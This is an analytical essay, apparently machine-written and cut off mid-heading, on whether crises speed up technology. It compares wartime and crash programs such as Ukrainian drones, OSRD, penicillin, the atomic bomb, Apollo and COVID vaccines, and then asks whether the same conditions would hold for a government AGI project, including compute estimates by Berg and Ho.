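Ukraine's many small buyers and sellers plausibly explain its speed, but Russia is a counterexample. Stepanenko expected Moscow's growing control over volunteer drone makers to slow Russia's development of AI drones. Yet Russia used fiber-optic drones widely before Ukraine did, and it began mass-producing jet drones before Ukraine had enough interceptors to stop them. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* concludes that Ukraine seems to have lost its lead in tactical adaptation.

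The two approaches may suit different problems. A brigade knows which small drone it needs this month, but it has little reason to pay for an interceptor against a threat that has not yet appeared. Central authorities have to pay for that, and Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to foresee the jet drones.

Ukraine's small manufacturers also depend on foreign suppliers. China has banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian interceptors. After three days, every mission using the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska.

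### How autonomous the drones are

The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Software that stays locked on a target the pilot chose does not meet this definition.

Even this limited autonomy could be very valuable. CSIS found that it raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) puts the price of a guidance module at $50 to $100. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 75% would reduce the cost per hit to $800.

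Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, was more doubtful in June 2025. She quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". The cameras could not recognize targets at 500 metres, and the drones had trouble following moving ones. She judged that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale. The CSIS figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, so they may reflect good rather than typical conditions. Both accounts describe limited use. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the number it built that year.

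The technology has since spread, and in October 2026 NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using a drone that flies the last 500 metres by itself. A person still chooses the target, but NPR's reporter watched one drone lock onto a moving car and follow it after the pilot let go of the controls.

Some Russian designs go further and can find, select and strike a target with no operator, according to Kryzhanivska. She reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, but a person may have chosen their targets beforehand. Fully autonomous weapons are probably a small part of the fighting. In the National Guard, 70% of drones are on cables, so a human pilot can still control them until they hit.

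Ground robots are less advanced. In 2026 President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without any infantry. People may still have steered the robots by remote control, as they did in a similar attack in December 2024. In December 2026 a Ukrainian brigade tested AI navigation on a ground robot in combat, a world first according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).

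### What drones changed in the fighting

Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French research institute cited in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Russian infantry used to attack in groups of 30 to 50, but drones have made groups of that size too easy to spot and hit.

Those numbers can make individual drones seem more effective than they are. The New York Times' *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* describes a Russian tank, covered in a shell of welded plates, that survived two dozen drone strikes before another set it on fire. According to CSIS, at least 80% of strikes without autonomous guidance failed.

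Drones have not given either side a decisive advantage. Re: Russia attributes the stalemate largely to drones, because neither army can gather a large force without the other seeing and attacking it. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, while more than 400,000 of its soldiers were killed or wounded. Drones have probably helped Ukraine more, since it has fewer soldiers and is mostly defending.

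### Adapted or invented

Most of the hardware came from older technology. Russia's propeller-driven attack drones follow an Iranian design, and Ukrainian engineers built much of their recognition software on free computer-vision tools. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the self-guiding drone that NPR saw, had sold a million cameras for watching pets. The cheap interceptor drone is closer to a wartime invention, though it also uses familiar parts. The most original developments were organizational, especially a market in which front-line units choose their own weapons and the state pays for them.

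The war sped up military adoption of drones far more than it sped up the underlying technology. Armies had largely ignored armed hobby drones for five years after seeing them in Iraq, so without the war, mass use might not have come until 2030 or 2035. Instead it came about three years after the invasion, which suggests the war sped up adoption by a factor of roughly 3 to 4. The dates are guesses. The speedup for autonomy is probably smaller, because civilian companies were already improving cameras, chips and image recognition for their own customers.

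## Do crises invent technologies or deploy what is already within reach?

The drones in Ukraine were mostly older hardware that an army learned to use in a new way, whereas the atomic bomb depended on a chain reaction that nobody had produced when the Second World War began. Historians and economists disagree about which case is more typical of a crisis. Some think emergencies mainly use up existing scientific knowledge. Others think war and the threat of war have brought major technologies forward by many years, and still others think war mostly takes people and machines away from more useful work.

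### The backlog of basic research

James Conant, Bush's deputy during the war, wrote in 1947 that urgency had meant that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account." Gross and Sampat summarize his view as saying that the time for basic research is before a crisis. OSRD mostly followed this rule.

Bush drew the same lesson, writing in a passage quoted by the Manhattan Institute that the wartime advances were possible only because of "a large backlog of scientific data" from the years before. His 1945 report to President Truman called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". Córdova (2023), a former head of the National Science Foundation, writes in *Celebrating NSF’s 70th Birthday* that this line is just as relevant today.

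Bush wanted the government to pay for basic research in peacetime and let scientists direct it, but others without that motive have reached similar conclusions. The historian John Nef argued in 1950 that war seems to produce new technology because armies suddenly buy more of what earlier science has made possible. *The Science Before the War* (The New Atlantis, 2020) argues that the famous inventions of the Second World War followed long and often unpredictable paths from earlier discoveries.

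The answer depends partly on how far back one looks, as a dispute in the 1960s showed. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) recounts that HINDSIGHT, a Pentagon study, examined twenty years of research behind twenty weapons systems and found that most of the important steps had a military purpose. Studies for the National Science Foundation looked much further back and found that science with no military purpose had mattered more. Both findings could be right, because the last steps toward a weapon are usually engineering for that weapon.

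### A customer for the early versions

Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, once shared Nef's view. He changed his mind after studying general-purpose technologies, which affect many industries. His book covers mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and space technology. He concludes that military research and purchases substantially sped up the commercial development of all six, and he doubts that nuclear power would have been developed at all without them.

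The military often paid for early versions of technologies that were too expensive or too risky for other customers. Ruttan (2006) gives the example of the Boeing 707. Boeing's engineers were considering a jet airliner in the late 1940s, but the company doubted that sales would cover the cost of developing one. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the problem. By 1953 the Army was also paying for about half of transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and as late as 1960 military and related buyers accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales.

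Ruttan also imagined a history of computing uninfluenced by the Second World War or the Cold War. In this version, the first commercial electronic computer appears in 1960 instead of 1952, and a practical integrated circuit in 1968 instead of 1958. By these dates, the military shortened the time from John Atanasoff's 1940 demonstration of an electronic computer to the first commercial one from 20 years to 12, a speedup of about 1.7 times.

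He calls these dates subjective, and some look too late. He estimates 1992 for the specialized computer that routes messages between networks, more than twenty years after it actually appeared. But Donald Davies, at a civilian British laboratory, proposed the same basic method in the mid-1960s, at about the same time as an American defense researcher. Since two people had the idea so close together, a twenty-year delay seems unlikely, although someone would still have had to pay for the network.

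*Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book in a journal on the economics of peace and security, found its research "too casual" to support its conclusions. Ruttan's industry histories are more convincing than his dates, but they support a narrower claim than the book's title suggests. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor to improve telephone equipment, and Ruttan leaves its date unchanged in his imagined history. Military money mainly affected what happened after the invention.

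Much of that money also came from decades of steady military spending, with no sudden shock. The US government set up its first arsenals in the 1790s, but the Army did not receive guns with fully interchangeable parts until 1823. Ruttan's evidence is therefore more relevant to long-term military support than to crash programs.

### Did the war make factories less efficient?

The economic historian Alexander Field asks what mobilization did to American industry as a whole. He measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it:

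productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × labor growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

The weights are the rough shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) mainly compares 1941 with 1948. It treats both as peacetime years, since the country had done only about 5% of its 1940–1945 defense spending by the attack on Pearl Harbor.

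Manufacturing output grew by 1.98% a year between those dates and hours of work by 1.94%, according to Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*. His later work puts the growth of capital at 6.75% a year, including factories that the government owned. Productivity growth was therefore

1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) = −1.40% a year

US manufacturing was about 9% less productive in 1948 than in 1941, although its productivity had grown by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. The decline was much steeper during the war years. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that productivity fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, which adds up to about 18%.

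The wartime figure is less certain because weapons kept changing, which makes them hard to compare. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, then 100 B-29s count as 300 B-24s and bomber prices did not rise. If it was worth only two, they count as 200 and prices rose by half. No market existed to settle the question, and government statisticians assumed that weapons prices were flat.

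The economist Robert Gordon takes the opposite view. He calls the war an "economic miracle" and argues that manufacturers kept what they had learned, because people do not forget. Shipyards and aircraft factories did need far fewer hours per ship or plane as they gained practice. Field accepts this but replies that the learning was mostly specific to products the country soon stopped making. Factories also lost time when they switched products, and shortages interrupted their work.

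Field's explanation is persuasive for Liberty ships and bombers, but the size of the decline depends heavily on how he counts capital. His earlier estimate, which left out government-owned factories, showed a decline of only 0.55% a year. Output per hour was almost unchanged between 1941 and 1948. Much of the measured decline therefore reflects the factories and machines the country built for war more than any loss of workers' skill. Outside manufacturing, productivity rose, especially in railroads, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade.

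Field's calculation also cannot by itself show what would have happened in peacetime, because it assumes that manufacturing would have kept improving as fast as it did in the 1930s. That is a demanding standard, since his *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026) calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century.

Rockoff (2025) raises a different objection in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. He accepts that few wartime production methods were useful later, but suggests that success made engineers more confident and companies more willing to fund them. His father, a rubber chemist, filed 0.5 successful patent applications a year during the war and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff thinks the main reason for the increase was the growth of his father's company, and he found no sign that specific wartime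 lessons contributed. Greater confidence is plausible, but nobody has found a good way to measure it.

Field and Ruttan disagree less than they seem to, because a war can bring a few devices forward while making the average factory less efficient. Field also mentions the economist David Mitch's suggestion that the war permanently raised American military spending, but treats this as a political effect and leaves it out of his account. That spending paid for many of the technologies in Ruttan's book, so the omission probably makes the war's long-run effect on technology look smaller than it was.

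### The cases compared

| Case | Shown before the shock | Found during the crisis | Were others close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home | Pulse radar | How to direct fighters with it | Yes, Germany |
| Cavity magnetron | Working laboratory tubes | How to get strong pulses from a portable tube | Yes, Japan |
| Mass-produced penicillin | Purified drug, fermentation of other products | Better molds and growth media | Partly, Germany |
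| Synthetic penicillin | Purified drug | Its structure, but no practical process | No |
| Colossus | Electronic counters, reliable valve equipment | The cipher machine's structure and a test for its settings | No |
| Stored-program computer | Turing's universal machine | A practical electronic design | Partly, Atanasoff and Zuse |
| Synthetic rubber | Recipe and German factories | Large-scale butadiene production | Yes, already in use |
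| Nuclear reactor | Fission | A self-sustaining chain reaction | Yes, Paris |
| Implosion bomb | Fission | Plutonium and a way to compress it | No |
| Moon landing | Satellites and large rockets | How to join spacecraft in orbit | Partly, Soviet Union |
| Cure for cancer | Little about how cancer starts | Cancer genes in normal cells | No |
| Synthetic fuels | Fuel from coal | Little at commercial scale | Yes, South Africa |
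| HIV vaccine | Vaccines against other viruses | No reliable way to produce the right antibodies | No |
| COVID-19 vaccines | mRNA, its coating, the spike's shape | Proof of protection in people | Yes, several countries |
| Drones in Ukraine | Armed hobby drones | Ways around jamming | Yes, Russia |

Seven of these technologies were clearly within reach before the shock: Chain Home, the magnetron, mass-produced penicillin, synthetic rubber, synthetic fuels, the COVID-19 vaccines and drones. All succeeded except synthetic fuels, which failed mainly because oil became cheap. Efforts succeeded much less often when nobody had already demonstrated the principle. The reactor and the implosion bomb worked, but the searches for synthetic penicillin, a cure for cancer and an HIV vaccine all missed their original goals.

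This supports Conant, with two reservations. First, the cases are not a random sample. Second, funders in a hurry prefer projects that look likely to finish in time, so a list of crisis programs will contain many technologies that were already within reach. Gross and Sampat report that Bush prioritized the atomic bomb over advanced rockets because it was more likely to be ready during the war. The pattern in the table therefore partly reflects what governments chose to attempt, which makes it weaker evidence of what a crisis can achieve.

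Russia's drones, in the last column, are limited evidence that the technology was coming anyway, because Russia developed them under the same wartime pressure as Ukraine. The magnetron and synthetic rubber are better evidence, because other countries had them before the shock reached Britain or the United States.

### Discoveries made under pressure

Implosion is probably the hardest case to reconcile with the view that crises only use existing knowledge. Los Alamos turned to it only after finding that the gun design would not work with reactor-made plutonium. Pre-war research could not have revealed this problem, because nobody had yet identified plutonium. The project needed new science and produced it in time for the bomb to be used in the war.

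Colossus is a hard case for a different reason. Its parts were familiar to telephone engineers, but the machine was useful only because William Tutte had worked out how the German cipher machine was built and how to attack it. Nobody could have done this research in advance, because the enemy had designed the cipher machine and kept it secret. The same is true of research on an enemy's new ways to jam drones or set off roadside bombs. A country can train mathematicians and engineers before a war, but they cannot study an opponent's methods until the opponent adopts them.

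OSRD did not always follow Conant's rule. Its uranium committee's first request to Bush was for money to measure the fundamental constants of fission. The agency's official historian credited the success of MIT's Radiation Laboratory partly to "extensive research in fundamentals."

Still, the people who made these discoveries had good reason to think their goals were possible. By 1944 physicists were confident that enough plutonium would explode if brought together quickly, but they needed a faster way to do it. Tutte could reason that the cipher had a regular structure, since German operators with the same machine could read the messages. In both cases the crisis forced people to find a new route to a goal, and they could tell when they had found it.

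The search for a cure for cancer had no such goal. The first nuclear chain reaction is the best example here of crisis funding leading to the demonstration of a new principle, although someone would probably have produced one within a few years anyway.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Conant's view. In crises, people mostly develop and deploy technologies whose principles are already known. Crises can also force important discoveries, especially when the goal is clear and there is good reason to think it achievable. There is little evidence that urgency and money can produce a missing principle on schedule.

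### Lasting effects on American invention

A crisis can also change what people work on after it ends. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, studied this using OSRD's records in the National Archives. OSRD contracts had led to nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents. Because this wartime research was so concentrated in certain regions, Gross and Sampat could compare later invention there with invention elsewhere.

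Gross and Sampat found that the heavily involved regions, including the areas around Boston and what became Silicon Valley, had decades of growth in invention, followed by new companies and jobs. *Crisis Innovation* does not give a single estimate of the effect. The growth does not seem to depend on how many government-funded patents a region produced after the war, which suggests that continued government funding was not the main cause. Gross and Sampat think it is more likely that researchers and companies attracted others to the same places, though they call this evidence preliminary.

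OSRD chose places that were already strong, so some might have pulled ahead without it. A region can also grow by attracting people who would otherwise have invented elsewhere, so comparing regions shows where invention moved but not how much it increased nationwide.

The war also changed the direction of research. Medical research received less than 5% of OSRD's budget, but Gross and Sampat say it helped lead to a postwar surge in drug development. The radar program left behind trained engineers, manufacturers and a large military customer, which helped start new electronics industries.

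Wartime secrecy had the opposite effect. From 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. At the height of the war, these orders covered more than half of the patents in some sensitive fields, and up to 90% in a few. Gross found that companies that received the orders but had no government contracts moved away from patenting in those fields, and that secrecy made it harder for others to build on the inventions.

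A lasting change in the direction of invention can have effects for much longer than the early arrival of one device. If a war brings a device forward from 1955 to 1945, people gain ten years of use, because they would have had it from 1955 anyway. Suppose instead that 100 of a country's 1,000 inventors work in electronics before a war and 200 do afterward. If all of them are equally productive, the country now gets twice as many electronics inventions every year, but about 11% fewer of everything else. The total is unchanged, so whether the country is better off depends on which inventions it gained and lost.

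Nuclear power shows how such a change can go wrong. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, which led directly to the design of an early civilian power plant. In 1962 the country had seven prototype plants using various designs, but by the middle of the decade experimentation had ended and water-cooled reactors were the standard. Ruttan thinks the industry settled on this design too early and has had trouble moving away from it since.

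## Which conditions went with large speedups

Prior knowledge cannot fully explain success, since synthetic fuels failed even though that knowledge existed, and the atomic bomb succeeded without it. Accounts of crash programs also credit clear goals, generous customers, strong leaders and freedom from red tape.

The table compares thirteen programs on seven conditions. The first seven succeeded and the last six failed. A known principle means the technology was already within reach. A ready buyer is willing to pay almost any price until the work is done. Movable resources are skilled people and factories that can switch from other work. Relaxed rules means officials set aside their usual procedures for contracts, competition, testing or budgets.

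| Program | Known principle | One measurable goal | Ready buyer | Movable resources | Parallel approaches | One authority | Relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Natural penicillin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Synthetic rubber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Atomic bomb | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
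| US Moon landing | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drones in Ukraine | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Clear yes, of 7 successes* | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Synthetic penicillin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War on Cancer | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Synthetic fuels | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
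| HIV vaccine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Roadside bombs | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Soviet Moon rocket | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| *Clear yes, of 6 failures* | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

These ratings are judgments, and some could reasonably be different. Every condition appears in at least one failure, so no single condition is sufficient. Synthetic penicillin failed with all but the first, so even the other six together are not enough.

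The conditions are weak predictors of the size of a speedup. Most estimates for the successes fall between 2 and 5, including those for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. The magnetron and the COVID-19 vaccines may have had larger speedups, but those estimates are very rough.

### What the failures also had

Parallel approaches were about as common among the failures as among the successes. They clearly helped the atomic bomb project, but any program with enough money can pay for them, so using them is weak evidence that it will succeed. The Pentagon's office for defeating roadside bombs grew into a $21 billion organization, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and tried hundreds of ideas. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) reports that, ten years after the office opened, an inspector general found that the armed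 services and commanders still had not supplied enough data for some projects to show whether the equipment worked.

Most of the failures also had a ready buyer, and most had a measurable target, but a target doesn't help much if nobody has a reason to meet it. At one point the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had awarded contracts for two projects with a combined output of 9,500 barrels a day, about 2% of its 1987 target, according to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*.

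### Comparing similar programs

A known principle, movable resources and relaxed rules separate the successes from the failures about equally well, so we can't rank them from the counts. Comparing programs that were alike in most other ways is more informative.

The best such pair is natural and synthetic penicillin. The same agency backed both in the same war, with the same military customer and some of the same companies. Gross and Sampat note that OSRD had the extra power to make contractors in the synthesis program license their patents to one another for a reasonable royalty. The main difference was that companies already knew how to grow molds in tanks, while nobody knew the structure of the molecule the chemists were trying to build.

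Synthetic rubber and synthetic fuels were both expensive substitutes that other countries had already made, but only rubber kept its buyer. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985) reports that the Great Plains coal gasification plant had met its performance criteria for commercial operation. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation approved up to $720 million in price guarantees for it, but the Department of Energy, which had guaranteed the plant's main loan, rejected the deal because oil and gas prices were too low for the project to be economical.

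The American and Soviet Moon programs are a weaker comparison, because they differed in much more than whether one authority could settle disputes.

### When private users have to adopt the result

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the energy research that the US government began funding after the 1973 oil embargo.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
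|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion over 5 years | $98 billion over 14 years | $118 billion over 35 years |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion ($7 billion in 1975–1980) |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Energy research, in the last row, disappointed despite heavy government spending. From 1975 to 1980 it received as much per year as Apollo did on average, and almost twice as much as the bomb. But this money was divided among many technologies, so each received far less than the total.

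The Congressional Research Service puts more weight on goals and customers. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each had one goal, and the government was the only customer. Energy research was supposed to diversify the country's energy sources, produce commercially competitive technologies and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Private companies and households would decide whether to buy the results.

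Mowery, Nelson and Martin use this point in *Technology policy and global warming* to argue against a Manhattan Project for climate change. The agencies that developed the bomb and the Moon rocket also used them, so they did not have to persuade anyone else to adopt them. Clean energy technologies have to replace equipment that already works, in businesses as different as power stations and dairy farms. New technologies are usually expensive and unreliable at first, and they improve partly through use. Buyers will often choose a mature rival instead, especially if the price of fossil fuels leaves out the damage they cause.

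Mowery and colleagues recommend a carbon tax or a cap on emissions, public support for early users, and decades of research funding. Part of their evidence comes from the history of computer networks. Britain and France both had publicly funded prototypes by the early 1970s, but the American network was larger and connected a wider range of institutions, which sped up the development of new uses.

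The argument fits synthetic fuels very well, but synthetic rubber is a partial exception, because private factories adopted it when natural rubber ran short. Private users are probably a serious obstacle only when they can keep using the old product. A crisis can prevent that, but usually only while it lasts.

### Proposals to reuse Operation Warp Speed

Politicians have called for a "Warp Speed" for Alzheimer's disease and other problems. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, warns that for most problems the benefits of such a program would not justify its cost. It puts the vaccine program's cost at about $13 billion, which is lower than most estimates and equal to about 12 hours of the pandemic's losses. Few other problems cause losses as large as the pandemic's.

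The think tank picks out four features that other programs could copy:

- a clear goal for a product that companies can make without a major scientific breakthrough
- purchase commitments and other payments that reduce companies' risk
- close coordination across the government
- faster regulation

Operation Warp Speed gave each vaccine its own coordination team, and every agency except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. Suitable goals for a similar program might include a universal flu vaccine or carbon capture, where the government can say exactly what it wants and check whether it got it. New consumer products are less suitable because nobody knows in advance what people will want.

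This advice is sensible, but some of these features may be hard to reproduce without an emergency. The Institute for Progress itself says that this kind of White House support usually appears only in a crisis, and that companies and officials probably could not sustain the same commitment in normal times. Without that support and commitment, coordination and quick regulation would be much harder.

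The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, proposes two tests for deciding whether to start such a program. First, most of the people involved, including companies, officials and the relevant public, should agree on an urgent and specific goal. Second, the basic research should be finished. The group suggests level 5 or higher on the government's nine-step scale of technology readiness, which means the technology has worked in a laboratory as part of a system that is at least partly integrated. New desalination methods would qualify, but a cure for cancer would not, because there are too many kinds of cancer, each with its own research problems.

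These tests do fairly well on the older cases, except for the atomic bomb, which would have failed them. Mass-produced penicillin would have passed, while the War on Cancer and the HIV vaccine would have failed. The synthetic fuels program would probably have failed too, since both oil companies and environmentalists opposed it.

Both proposals rely heavily on information from people who ran Warp Speed. The Institute for Progress used a book by one of the program's leaders and interviews with its staff, and the Federation of American Scientists used notes from a conference attended by those who ran the program. Participants know the program best, but they are not well placed to judge which parts of it were unnecessary.

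### The case for copying OSRD

Gross and Sampat think people looking for a wartime model pay too much attention to the Manhattan Project. OSRD, which ran the early bomb research, also worked on radar, rockets, malaria and dozens of other problems for several armed services and Allied governments.

A pandemic also creates many problems at once. Warp Speed produced vaccines, but Gross and Sampat point out that the United States had no comparable program for diagnostic tests, contact tracing or safety in schools. Researchers crowded into some questions and neglected others, and nobody was responsible for sorting good evidence from bad. Gross and Sampat suggest creating a special agency the government could activate in a crisis, or giving existing agencies emergency contracts they could use quickly.

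They also see limits to the model. OSRD could draw on hundreds of companies and dozens of universities, but the United States now has thousands of capable companies and nearly 300 research universities, which would be harder to direct from one office. Political divisions and private users would add to the difficulty.

A broad portfolio does not depend on any one project. OSRD could fail to synthesize penicillin and still help win the war. But breadth is not enough on its own. The Pentagon's roadside bomb office also ran hundreds of projects for a military customer, but OSRD did better, probably partly because it sent scientists to the front, where they could see whether the devices worked. It is hard to be sure because OSRD is a single case.

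### How much thirteen cases can show

Thirteen programs are very few for testing seven conditions. If each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and most have never occurred.

Some of the pattern could also be due to chance. Six of the thirteen programs clearly had a known principle. If six programs were picked at random, at least five would be successes about 8% of the time. If each of the seven conditions independently had an 8% chance of separating successes from the other programs that well, the probability that at least one would do so is over 40%.

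The conditions also tend to occur together. All eight programs with clearly relaxed rules took place during a war or the COVID-19 pandemic, and none of the other five did. Relaxed rules may have saved time, or they may only be a sign of an emergency in which people also worked harder and spent more. Most of the cases are also famous, which introduces selection bias. Anyone rating them knows how they turned out, and can easily see strong leadership in a success and confusion in a failure.

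Even so, a known principle best separates the successes from the failures. The count alone cannot establish this, but the two penicillin programs also support it, and they are the closest thing here to a controlled experiment. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson reached a similar conclusion from different examples. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they argue that research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves a technology that already works. Vaccines have made great progress this way, while a century of research has produced no comparably reliable method of teaching children to read.

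The atomic bomb is the largest counterexample. When Bush took the project to Roosevelt in October 1941, he acknowledged that the case for a bomb rested only on laboratory data. Fermi's pile worked a year later, but according to Gross and Sampat, it would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

The bomb and synthetic penicillin have the same rating for every condition in the table, so those conditions don't explain why only the bomb succeeded. The bomb project had far more money, but a more likely reason is that physicists could estimate in advance what they needed, while chemists were still arguing about penicillin's chemical structure.

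## Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Like the physicists who planned the bomb, AI companies can estimate part of what they need in advance. They can forecast fairly well how much better a model will predict text if they train it with more computing power. But nobody can calculate how well a model must predict text before it can do everything people can.

### How to tell when general AI is within reach

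In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was one Manhattan Project away. They defined AGI as AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain. They answered that researchers must already have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, so that a huge engineering effort could build AGI within a few years. They called this stage the "runway".

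The key condition, in their view, is whether many people can work on the problem at once. Even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into tasks such as isotope separation and metallurgy.

Governments can also misjudge when a technology is understood well enough for a large, well-funded project to succeed. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on a program whose goal resembled AGI. The program failed because the field understood far too little about what AGI would require.

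Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AI was probably not on the runway yet, and listed signs that would show it was getting closer. One was a known relation between resources and results, which labs now partly have. A language model's first training stage, pretraining, teaches it to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

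Levin and Maas counted a sudden jump in funding as another sign, reasoning that a lab that attracted far more money had probably found a way to use it. In 2020 no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. AI companies have since attracted far more than that, although investors can be wrong. The sign most clearly missing is a goal as definite as exploding a bomb or landing on the Moon.

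### A forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that governments ignore a threat until it is close and then react all at once. For example, many American officials dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020, but within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

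He expected a similar change of mood after a frightening event, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure or the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs. The labs might then merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, without necessarily being nationalized. Congress might provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

His description of governments fits several earlier cases. The British War Office ignored pulse radar in 1931, and the United States cut its synthetic rubber plans months before it lost its supply of natural rubber from Asia. But a frightened government could also respond by restricting AI. In December 2026 the leading American labs were still separate, competing companies, though his forecast has up to two years left.

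Most of his reasons for a government project concern secrecy, safety and control over a powerful weapon. He expects researchers to move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring. So even if he is right that the project will happen, it might develop AI no faster than the companies would have.

### What pooled computing could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much a national project would speed up AI training. They imagined the government pooling the country's AI chips and spending as much, relative to GDP, as it had on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. They measured training runs by the number of arithmetic operations.

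| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Spending each year for three years | $244 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, NASA's peak share during Apollo |
| Share spent on hardware | 80% |
| Computing speed per dollar | 22 billion operations a second, improving by 30% a year |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
| Share of top speed achieved | 40% |
| Gain from less precise arithmetic | 2 times |

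Because chips improve by 30% a year, three years of purchases buy as much computing as 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or about four, years at the first year's prices. The size of the training run is therefore

0.8 × 4 × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

Berg and Ho also estimated separately, from the growth of sales at Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates. It is about 500 times the largest training run they knew of in July 2025, xAI's Grok 3, and about 10,000 times GPT-4's.

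The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it takes about four and a half years to grow 500-fold, so a run of this size would normally arrive around the end of 2029. Reaching it two years sooner is a speedup of about 1.8 times, measured from mid-2025, which is slightly below most of the estimates for successful crash programs. This speedup applies only to the size of training runs, and a model's capability does not grow in proportion to the computing power used to train it.

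The government did not start such a project in 2025, but it could still pool chips that companies have bought for themselves. According to Berg and Ho, this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equal to about a year of normal growth.

#### Whether there is enough electricity

Berg and Ho estimated that the pooled chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the country could supply this, partly because it was due to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

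This estimate is probably too low. It seems to assume that chips running at 40% of their top speed use only 40% of their full power, but chips use a good deal of power even while they wait for data. If they used full power throughout, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts (7.4 ÷ 0.4), more than twice the new gas capacity. Splitting the training run among several sites would help, but power would be a much more serious limit than Berg and Ho suggest.

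### How much government money would add

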